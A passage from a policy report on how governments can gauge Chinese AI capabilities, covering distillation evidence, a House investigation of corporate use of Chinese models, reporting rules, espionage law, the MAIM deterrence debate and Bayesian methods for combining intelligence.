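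For now, distillation probably explains a good part of how quickly Chinese firms match new skills in American models, such as agentic coding, but much less of their ability to train large models cheaply. Cyber defenders can ignore whether a hacking skill was distilled, because it is equally dangerous either way. But forecasters need to distinguish copied skills from those a firm developed itself, because a firm that relies on copying will find it hard to take the lead.

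### The House investigation as a method

Business customers know things about foreign models that developers' logs don't show. In April 2026, the House committees on Homeland Security and on China began seeking some of this information by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the first letters asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what they had said to the developers.

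All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings and held closed-door roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. They published their report on 20 November, with a classified annex.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarised the companies' answers. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one could take six months but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

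Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the base model. Any company can rename and adapt an open-weight model in the same way, and its customers may never find out whose model they are using.

The committees could not trace most other uses. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid Chinese developers or signed contracts with them, so financial records would not have revealed the connection. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the leading open-model site over a year, according to Bot Mutiny, but downloads are a poor measure of use because a single one can serve millions of people and often serves nobody. The committees proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product.

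Usage data from intermediaries provide a little more evidence. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, handled more traffic for Chinese models than for American ones for 19 straight weeks up to early September, according to Chen and Li. Those figures would not include Airbnb's use of Qwen, because Airbnb runs the model itself.

The investigation was quick and obtained facts that no agency seems to have had. But its sample of three companies was very small and not random. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reports that the committees' letter to DoorDash cited a post by one of the company's founders about its use of Chinese models. The committees had also partly reached their conclusions in advance. Their April letter to Airbnb opened by describing a pattern of "large-scale theft" by Chinese laboratories (House Homeland Security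 Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

The committees mainly wanted to know how dependent American companies had become, so their published findings contain little about how good the models are. The internal evaluations could be much more informative. A company that compares Qwen with American models on its own support cases has a private test that no developer has trained a model to do well on. A government could ask 30 companies for such comparisons in a standard form every six months.

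### Reporting duties for cloud companies and investors

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. Cloud companies would also have had to report, within 15 days, any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with dangerous cyber abilities. President Biden's executive order on AI set an interim threshold for such models of 10^26 FLOP of training, on a cluster able to perform 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s).

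The department did not finish the rule before Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back. The department returned to the subject in November 2026 with its interim rule on remote access to computing power.

The 2024 threshold was far too high for monitoring Chinese firms. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about a thirtieth of that much compute. Z.ai could have rented at most roughly 28,000 H100s with its research budget in early 2026, and even a 90-day training run on all of them would have stayed below the threshold.

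FLOP are also the wrong unit for cloud companies, which know how many chip-hours they billed but not what the customer computed. A rule requiring them to report any foreign customer that uses more than a million H100-hours in three months would cover a training run the size of V3's, which took 2.8 million hours on similar chips in under two months. It would also cover large customers that only run finished models, so analysts would have to ask what the chips were used for.

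Treasury rules in force since January 2025 already require Americans who invest in certain Chinese AI companies to notify the department within 30 days of completing the deal.

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule for American investors |
|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
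| A model designed only for military, state intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Any other model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP | Allowed, but the investor must notify Treasury |

The programme has exceptions, notably for publicly traded shares, so an American can buy stock in MiniMax or Z.ai in Hong Kong without reporting it. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and gave Treasury until March 2027 to issue new regulations.

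These rules produce the least information about the most important firms. Once a company crosses 10^25 FLOP, Americans can't make new private investments in it, so no new American investor will see its accounts. A ban on renting chips to Chinese firms would likewise prevent new cloud records on those firms. The bans may well be worthwhile, but governments should count the lost information against them.

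### How far to trust these witnesses

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Restrictions on Chinese models would help Anthropic, because many customers choose those models for their price. Anthropic also supports export controls, and it argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its letter about Alibaba reached the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware.

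None of this makes the logs false, and some of the disclosures embarrass Anthropic. It had to admit that tens of thousands of fake accounts got past its controls, and that Alibaba's alleged traffic was far larger in September than in June.

However, the counts depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic says that resellers mix distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. If a reseller handled 20 million exchanges and only 8 million came from a Chinese laboratory, an investigator who attributed them all to the laboratory would report a campaign two and a half times its true size.

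Other companies have the opposite bias. DoorDash saves money with Chinese models and has a reason to say it could easily drop them. Cloud companies may lose sales if they examine their customers too closely. A government should therefore give more weight to a claim if an American developer and a satisfied user of Chinese models agree on it than if two American developers do.

Officials can also check the evidence themselves. They could draw a random sample of the accounts a developer has flagged and have technical staff attribute them again without seeing the developer's conclusions. They should ask how many suspicious accounts the developer investigated and cleared, since a company that never clears anyone is probably not investigating carefully. They can also test the developer's claims against the rival's later releases. If a developer says in March that a rival is copying its model's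 coding skills, the rival's summer release should be noticeably better at coding.

The developers' reports, the joint advisory and the House report are not three independent pieces of evidence, because the committees relied partly on the advisory and the agencies probably relied partly on the developers' logs.

### Privacy, customer trust and the limits on agencies

The logs that expose a distillation campaign also contain other customers' code, business plans and medical questions. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that provide communications or computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customers' messages and records to the government. It makes an exception when a company is protecting its own rights or property. How the act applies to chatbots isn't fully settled. The exception probably covers a report about fraudulent accounts,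 but probably not a continuous feed of everything Chinese users ask.

A company can search its own systems for its own reasons, but if officials direct the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Because resellers mix their customers' traffic, such a search could easily include Americans' data.

Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence agencies, treats American companies as "United States persons". Agencies may accept information that a company agrees to give about itself, but the CIA and the NSA may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. So an agency may ask Airbnb how well Qwen performs, but should not use the question to study Airbnb.

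Customers will decide for themselves whether to trust these arrangements. A German manufacturer that believes American developers pass its prompts to the NSA can download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers, where neither government sees its prompts. American developers would then lose both the customer and the records.

Governments can reduce this risk by asking for less data. For most monitoring, they need only the number of exchanges, the skills targeted, the dates and the suspected company. They can leave the prompts with the developer and obtain a court order in the few cases where they need to read them. Each developer could also publish how many such reports it makes a year, so that customers can see how rarely it shares information about them.

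## Secret sources and their legal limits

Published documents, tests, satellite images and companies' logs reveal little about the models a foreign firm has built but not released, what its leaders intend to do with them, or whether the state is secretly giving the firm orders. The people involved know these things, and some discuss them in private messages. Governments therefore also use human intelligence and signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals).

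### What insiders and intercepts can add

Human sources are most useful for revealing when a state is secretly directing an organisation's work. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed that his employer, Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, was the cover for a huge Soviet biological weapons programme. Satellite photographs of its buildings could not show whether the people inside were making vaccines or weapons. A government that suspected a Chinese AI company of secret military work would have much the same problem.

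An engineer may know how an unreleased model scored, or that a training run failed, but nothing about a meeting between the founder and a ministry. Intercepted messages can cover such meetings, but they often lack context, and people exaggerate to their colleagues. Scher suggests that governments could also follow payments for chip rental and hiring. Covert research needs few chips, so the people involved may be easier to find than the buildings. Scher writes that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier.

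Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight measures against secret AI projects. The proposal is modelled on an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher and Thiergart also favour insiders, because insiders can confirm many kinds of claim, including those about chip production and how a firm develops its models. Both works assume an international agreement that would make such reporting legitimate. Without one, a Chinese engineer who informs a foreign government risks prosecution for espionage, which can carry the death penalty.

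Insiders are therefore more likely to publish anonymously. In July 2025 a writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted an account alleging that one team had repackaged models from Alibaba and DeepSeek as its own. Huawei's laboratory denied copying Alibaba's model. If the account was true, Pangu's test scores overstated Huawei's skill at training models. But outsiders had no good way to confirm that the writer worked at Huawei.

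Even a source with a known identity can invent things. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story in its case for war in 2003. Analysts should look for independent confirmation, such as a chip purchase or a later model release.

### Does AI make spies more valuable?

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human sources more important. Mulligan, now at RAND, used to recruit and handle agents as a CIA case officer. He gives three arguments, which he considers largely independent.

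AI makes technical collection cheap, so more countries can do it well and each gains less of an advantage over the others. The remaining advantage comes from what machines can't reach, such as leaders' intentions and information on computers with no outside connection. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses, where the profit comes from what statistical models miss once every serious gambler has good ones.

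His second argument is that AI will fill electronic channels with convincing fakes, and a human agent can help tell which messages are real. His third is that deepfakes and possibly weaker encryption will make people trust electronic communication less, so meetings and other face-to-face methods will regain their value.

The first argument is stronger for intentions than for capabilities. If cheap technical collection shows a government what Moonshot's next model can do, it doesn't matter that other intelligence services have the same information.

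The second argument requires a very accurate agent. Mulligan imagines a state that makes ten fake phone calls for every real one, so only 9 per cent of intercepted calls are real. If an agent correctly judges nine in ten calls of each kind, his vouching for a call raises the chance that it is real to only 47 per cent. Such an agent is useful, but analysts would still need a second source.

The third argument is more about how agents pass on information than about what they know. Mulligan also describes a major drawback, which is that security services can use AI to search camera footage, recognise faces and notice unusual movements, making it more dangerous to meet anyone in person. The danger was already high. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Fabricators can also use language models to invent plausible reports.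 Good human sources may therefore become scarcer but individually more valuable, which Mulligan accepts is compatible with his argument.

He also assumes that people will still have access to the important information. If AI systems do more of a company's research, fewer employees will understand its unreleased models, though its leaders will presumably still decide what to release and whom to help.

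Mulligan's most practical proposal is to teach all case officers the basics of AI and keep them informed of what analysts want to know. His list of topics includes the performance and security of frontier models, evasion of export controls, and incidents in which developers lose control of a system. Without this training, an officer who hears about a failed training run won't know to report it.

### Known espionage against AI companies

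In the best-supported public case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models while working to set up an AI company in China. The verdict means that he intended to benefit the Chinese state, but it doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence sent him.

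Someone who steals secrets from an AI company may not be working for a state. The New York Times reported that a hacker broke into an internal forum at OpenAI in early 2023 and took details of the company's designs, and that executives thought he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The broadest claims come from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the firm's founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, spent a year researching the issue and visited a data centre with former special forces specialists. In April 2025 they concluded that all the leading American AI data centres were vulnerable to theft and sabotage. They reported one theft of intellectual property from a big technology company's data centre, and one attempted attack on another that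 could have shut it down for months. They also said a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

The published version names neither company and leaves out the details of the cheap attack. Outsiders can't check the two incidents or tell whether China was responsible. Gladstone also works in the field it says needs more attention. OpenAI replied that the claims about its security appeared outdated.

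The general claim that American AI developers have weak security has better support. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. A determined Chinese effort could therefore probably have stolen important secrets from American developers in 2025, but how often China did so is much less certain.

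There is less public evidence of American spying on Chinese AI firms. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to look for links with the Chinese military. In December 2024 China's national cyber emergency centre accused an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations. When attackers flooded DeepSeek's service with traffic in January 2025, a Chinese security firm traced the attack to American internet addresses, but attackers can rent computers in any country. None of this shows whether American agencies have sources inside DeepSeek or Moonshot. The United States tries spies in open court and has a press that publishes leaks, so the difference in public evidence is a poor guide to which country spies more.

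### The rule against stealing for companies

American policy permits spying on foreign companies but restricts the purpose. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) allows agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States, its allies or its partners, and not to give American companies a commercial advantage. The 2014 version of the rule added that finding trade or sanctions violations, or government direction of a company, did not count as seeking such an advantage. On that reading, the NSA may look for smuggled chips at DeepSeek but may not give DeepSeek's training methods to OpenAI.

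In September 2015 the United States got China to endorse part of this distinction. At a press conference with Xi Jinping, Obama said that his government did not carry out cyber economic espionage for commercial gain, and that the two countries had reached a common understanding. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* quotes the central promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give companies a competitive advantage. Officials were to meet twice a year to review how each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity.

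The understanding was a political promise. The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) listed it alongside items such as cooperation on Afghanistan. The promise covered hacking but not human spies, and a violation depended on intent, which is hard to prove. Chinese intrusions into foreign companies fell, but the security firm FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. By 2018 Washington was accusing China of breaking the promise.

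Beijing says it opposes commercial theft and is a major victim of hacking. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies in 2014, China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues and accused Washington of double standards. Chinese officials have some reason to doubt that the American distinction between commercial theft and spying for national security protects their companies, given what Snowden's documents revealed about Huawei. China also defines espionage broadly. Its revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", which could include an AI developer's internal records.

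France is more open than the United States about the economic purposes of intelligence. French law allows its services to use surveillance in support of the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. Pierre Marion, who ran the French foreign service in the early 1980s, later said that France and the United States competed in business and technology even though they were political allies. So not all of Washington's allies have adopted the American rule in the same form.

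The American rule is hard to apply to private AI companies because the same secret can matter to both security and business. Suppose the NSA learns that Moonshot has found a way to halve its training costs. Officials need to know this to forecast Chinese capabilities. Giving OpenAI the method would break the rule, but even telling OpenAI that Chinese costs will soon fall would help it plan. Agencies may also need a company's engineers to explain stolen documents, and those engineers will remember what they read when they return to their own work.

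A workable rule would let agencies warn every affected company about a threat, but never pass on a rival's methods, prices or business plans. Government engineers should examine the stolen material, and should wait a year or two before joining an AI company. These limits would be harder to enforce if the government owned shares in an AI developer, because officials would have a financial interest in its success. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in August 2025, and could take a similar one in an AI developer.

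### Suspicion, retaliation and secrecy

Efforts to catch foreign spies can seriously harm innocent researchers. The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. By late 2021, *MIT Technology Review* had identified 77 cases with roughly 150 defendants. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. Only a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and many of the others concerned undisclosed links with China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, over such links in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

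In a survey of 1,304 Chinese American scientists published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 72 per cent said they felt unsafe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but the result is still bad for a country that depends on such researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that people with first degrees from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American degrees. Investigators should act on evidence about conduct, such as copied files or false statements, not on nationality or family ties.

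Spying can also make lawful research harder. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. Beijing did not fully explain the case, so it is unclear whether the raid was retaliation for espionage, but it frightened people who check Chinese company records for foreigners. If a government's spies are caught inside a Chinese AI firm, Beijing may restrict foreign researchers and journalists, and the firm may stop publishing its methods.

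Perhaps the most dangerous possibility is that a rival mistakes spying for preparation for an attack, because a hacker who can read a company's training systems can often damage them too. In February 2024, American officials concluded that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in American power, water and transport networks to disrupt them in a crisis, partly because the targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. Access to an AI company would be more ambiguous, because it would be valuable for both spying and sabotage.

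Using intelligence for sabotage also has a precedent. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began giving France thousands of documents about Soviet theft of Western technology. Gus Weiss, who worked in the White House at the time, wrote that the United States used the documents to learn what Moscow wanted and then supplied it with flawed chips and designs.

### Deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

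Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to make the threat of sabotage explicit, in a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to achieving such control, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from trying. The proposed steps escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres.

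The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff, but MAIM relies on attacking before a rival succeeds instead of retaliating afterwards, so it depends on knowing what the rival is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this knowledge as a condition of stability, along with enough ability on each side to carry out sabotage.

A simple example shows how accurate the monitoring has to be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. An intelligence service would detect 80 per cent of such bids, but it would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is real is

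(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent

If the government attacked after every alarm, seven attacks in ten would be mistakes. Over ten years, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If better monitoring cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 80 per cent of alarms would be real.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that monitoring can be good enough. Chip counts are a weak guide to progress, a breakthrough could come faster than agencies can confirm it, and work may be spread over many laboratories. He thinks Chinese firms are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. Spying could also cause a crisis, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the technology.

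Other critics focus on the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI progress, unlike a nuclear launch, has no unmistakable moment at which to strike. Attacks on data centres might also fail or bring retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that unreliable intelligence could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the original proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers become very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes will remain.

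In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They draw a fairly specific line at a large group of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. In their view, a threat can deter even if its exact trigger is unclear, and small early attacks would show a rival where the line is. They also want states to agree on inspections and other checks, so that deterrence would rely less on spying over time.

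With the monitoring that governments are publicly known to have, a policy of striking a rival's AI developers on suspicion would be reckless. AI already does much of the work at leading developers, and from outside, a company whose AI systems do most of its research may look almost the same as one whose systems do all of it. A small attack meant as a warning could also look like the start of a large one. Fear of a rival's AI could still lead to attacks even if no government adopts such a policy.

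Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three steps, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, and lowering each by ten points would cut the result to 15 per cent.

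Delaney also notes that a government wanting MAIM to work might leave its developers somewhat open to foreign spies, so that rivals can see what they are doing and don't resort to missiles. But the same openness would let rivals steal the models.

Two RAND proposals would rely on resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry better able to survive an attack, so that a rival has less reason to launch one. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their own and learning as much as possible about the other's. His plan also needs good intelligence, but mistakes would do less harm, because a false alarm would waste money on defence rather than lead to an attack on another nuclear power.

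## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Officials deciding on an export control or a cyber defence budget need a single estimate, but tests, chip counts, satellite images, company logs and secret sources will often support different ones. Analysts can combine this evidence by starting with a probability and revising it as each new piece arrives. The CIA tried this on real problems in the 1970s, and two of its analysts wrote frankly about the difficulties.

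### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to know whether a Chinese company, Firm X, has a much better model than the ones it has released. Analysts first need a question with a definite answer. Whether Firm X is "near the frontier" is open to interpretation, so they could ask whether it has an unreleased model that would score 1,500 on the scale used by CAISI, the American testing centre. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on that scale. Firm X may never reveal the answer, so the analysts should also forecast something they can check, such as whether it will release a model with that score by 31 May.

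Next, they set a starting probability before looking at the new reports. If companies turned out to have such a model in two of the last ten comparable cases, 20 per cent is a reasonable starting point. In odds, that is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

Analysts then list rival explanations for the evidence they may see. Firm X may have finished the model, may still be training it, or may be exaggerating to attract investors. Without such a list, analysts tend to ask only whether a report fits the explanation they already favour.

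The rule for each new item comes from Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*:

revised odds = previous odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the analysts start with odds of 0.25 that Firm X has finished the model. A former employee then tells a diplomat that it has, and the analysts think this report is three times as likely if the model exists as if it doesn't. A news site then reports the same thing, and they think that report is twice as likely if the model exists as if it doesn't. The odds become 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 per cent.

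If the news site got its story from the same employee, the second report adds nothing, so the odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent. Analysts should therefore trace every report to its original source before multiplying. For example, the developers' logs and the American agencies' advisory on distillation shouldn't count as two independent sources.

Finally, the analysts publish the probability with a date and say how much it depends on the starting figure. After the same two independent reports, an analyst who started at 10 per cent would reach 40 per cent, and one who started at 30 per cent would reach 72 per cent.

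### What the CIA learned from using the method

Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how a CIA office applied this rule to the risk of war in the Middle East and elsewhere. Several analysts submitted relevant reports, a coordinator merged them into one list, and each analyst rated the items alone. Most items change an estimate very little. In one example, an Israeli minister calls the economy one of "war and scarcity". An analyst who thinks this remark is 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack, and 80 per cent likely if it isn't, should raise the chance of an attack only from 10 to 12 per cent.

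When the charts carried analysts' names, a few analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted. The office took the names off the main chart and let people record their hunches under their own names on a separate chart. None of the wars the office was watching for broke out. The method correctly gave them low probabilities, but its ability to warn of a war was never tested, so this record is only weak support for using it as an early warning system.

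Hearing nothing is also evidence, but it is easy to overlook because nobody files a report about it. Suppose companies with a model like the one Firm X is thought to have usually show it to large customers. Suppose also that a government would hear of such a showing 60 per cent of the time if Firm X had the model, and would hear a false rumour of one 10 per cent of the time if it did not. If the government hears nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, which would lower its estimate that Firm X has the model from 60 per cent to 40.

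Doubts about a source lower the ratio more than people expect. Suppose an honest insider would report the model 90 per cent of the time if it existed and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't, a ratio of 9. If there is an even chance that the insider is a fabricator who would tell the story half the time whether or not the model existed, the ratio falls to 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3. Zlotnick warns that analysts also tend to disbelieve reports that contradict their current view. In 1962, refugees' accounts of missiles in Cuba seemed less credible to people who thought Moscow would never do something so foolish.

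Evidence also becomes outdated. Schweitzer's office dropped old items and recalculated using only those from a fixed recent period. For AI companies, a period of about three months seems sensible for evidence about unreleased models, but a chip purchase stays relevant for years.

Zlotnick describes a subtler problem late in a crisis. Once a large country has openly threatened a small one, it is almost as likely to have troops at the border if it is bluffing as if it will invade, so seeing them there hardly changes the odds of an invasion. Similarly, a company a month away from finishing a model looks much like one that finished it last week. More chip counts won't distinguish the two cases, but information from an insider might.

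### Keeping score

Analysts can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. One score is little evidence of a team's accuracy, but the average score over 30 forecasts begins to show whether its forecasts can be trusted.

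National security officials do badly on this measure when they answer quickly. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 officials from over 40 countries. Statements they called 90 per cent likely were true less than 60 per cent of the time. Their average score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50 per cent to everything. They were also too ready to believe the statements they saw. When Friedman put a question to some officials and its opposite to others, the average answers added up to 110 per cent rather than 100.

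Officials chosen at random to spend about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). This is a real improvement, but they would have scored better still by always saying 50 per cent.

These were survey answers, not finished intelligence. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found too little confidence rather than too much. An agency therefore can't know which way to correct its estimates until it has scored them.

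### Choosing indicators in advance

Analysts should decide in advance what evidence would change their minds, because almost any event can seem to fit a theory afterwards. The lead times in this table are rough, and some firms will be faster or slower.

| Indicator | Source | Warning before release | Ease of faking | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre under construction | Satellite images | 1–2 years | Hard | Limit on future computing power |
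| Large chip orders or cloud contracts | Company accounts | 6–18 months | Hard for listed firms | Likely size of the next training run |
| Hiring for a new type of chip or skill | Job advertisements | 6–12 months | Easy | The firm's technical plans |
| Unexplained payments for chips or staff | Financial intelligence | Months | Moderate | Chance of a secret project |
| Heavy questioning of a rival's model | Developers' logs | Weeks to months | Moderate | Skills the next model will have |
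| Claim that a model is finished | Insiders | Weeks to months | Easy | Chance of an unreleased model |
| Orders from officials to a firm | Intercepted messages | Varies | Moderate | Who controls the firm |
| High scores in a launch announcement | The company | None | Easy | Very little until others test it |
| High scores on private tests | Government testers | None | Hard | Present ability |
| Rapid automation of offices or factories | Economic data | None | Moderate | Benefit the rival gets from AI |

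A government that wants a year's warning has to accept a less certain estimate, because the earliest indicators mostly show what a firm could do, and evidence of what it has done comes later.

Economic data belong on the list because the effects of widely used systems give a rough idea of what those systems can do, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Scher adds a more aggressive source, sting operations in which officials pose as organisers of a secret project and try to recruit researchers or rent chips. Stings could expose people willing to take part, but they would need careful legal limits at home, and a rival would treat any on its territory as espionage.

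### Strong scores from a company with few chips

Evidence often conflicts. Suppose a company with very little known computing power releases a model that matches the best American ones on public tests. Analysts should consider each possible explanation separately rather than average the evidence and call the company moderately capable, because the explanations have different consequences. The company may have trained its model for the tests, which would be little cause for worry, or it may have chips nobody has counted, which would mean that chips are getting past export controls.

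The table uses invented numbers to show how two new pieces of evidence affect four explanations. First, the model does as well on a private test as on the public ones. The analysts judge this 10 per cent likely if the firm trained for the public tests, 50 per cent if it relied on distillation, and 80 per cent under each of the other two explanations. Then outside engineers reproduce the savings in computing that the firm described. The analysts judge this 90 per cent likely if better methods were the main explanation, 20 per cent if the firm trained for the public tests, and 30 per cent under each of the other two.

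| Main explanation | At the start | After the private test | After the engineers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the public tests | 30% | 6% | 2% |
| Distillation | 25% | 24% | 14% |
| Better methods | 25% | 39% | 66% |
| Uncounted chips | 20% | 31% | 18% |

The private test made both explanations, better methods and uncounted chips, more likely, so analysts who considered only one would have thought it confirmed. The explanations can all be partly true. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. It attributes this to a design that saves computation, though distillation may also have helped.

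In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue that American observers of DeepSeek overlooked the possibility of better methods because they assumed progress always needed more advanced hardware. Chinese engineers instead wrote software that exploited the particular chips they had. This technique was decades old but had become less common while computing power was getting cheaper every year.

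### The Soviet bomb came too early

In October 1946, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. According to the National Security Archive, analysts repeated the 1953 date three weeks after the test, and three days before President Truman announced it.

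Langan Riekhof and Lin say the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb at least five years earlier than Americans had estimated, but the 1948 memo they cite was off by just under four years.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) finds that estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise and less accurate as analysts worked on them. The analysts used America's project as a timetable, so they made too little allowance for Soviet spying, for German scientists working in the Soviet Union, and for the enormous advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. They also relied on pre-war geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium.

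A source in East Germany supplied strong evidence against the surveys. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and this much could have helped produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the calcium implied two plutonium reactors, but they then concluded that Soviet uranium reserves couldn't support a project that large.

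The analysts had treated the estimate of the reserves as a fact instead of giving it a probability. Schweitzer warns against this because if analysts give an explanation a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. By 1946 the Soviet Union was using uranium from the Urals that the analysts didn't know about.

According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton instead blames organisation. One general had been in charge of wartime intelligence on Germany's bomb, while the later effort against the Soviet Union was much less centralised. That may well have contributed, but the calcium reports did reach the people making the estimate.

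### The missiles that were not there

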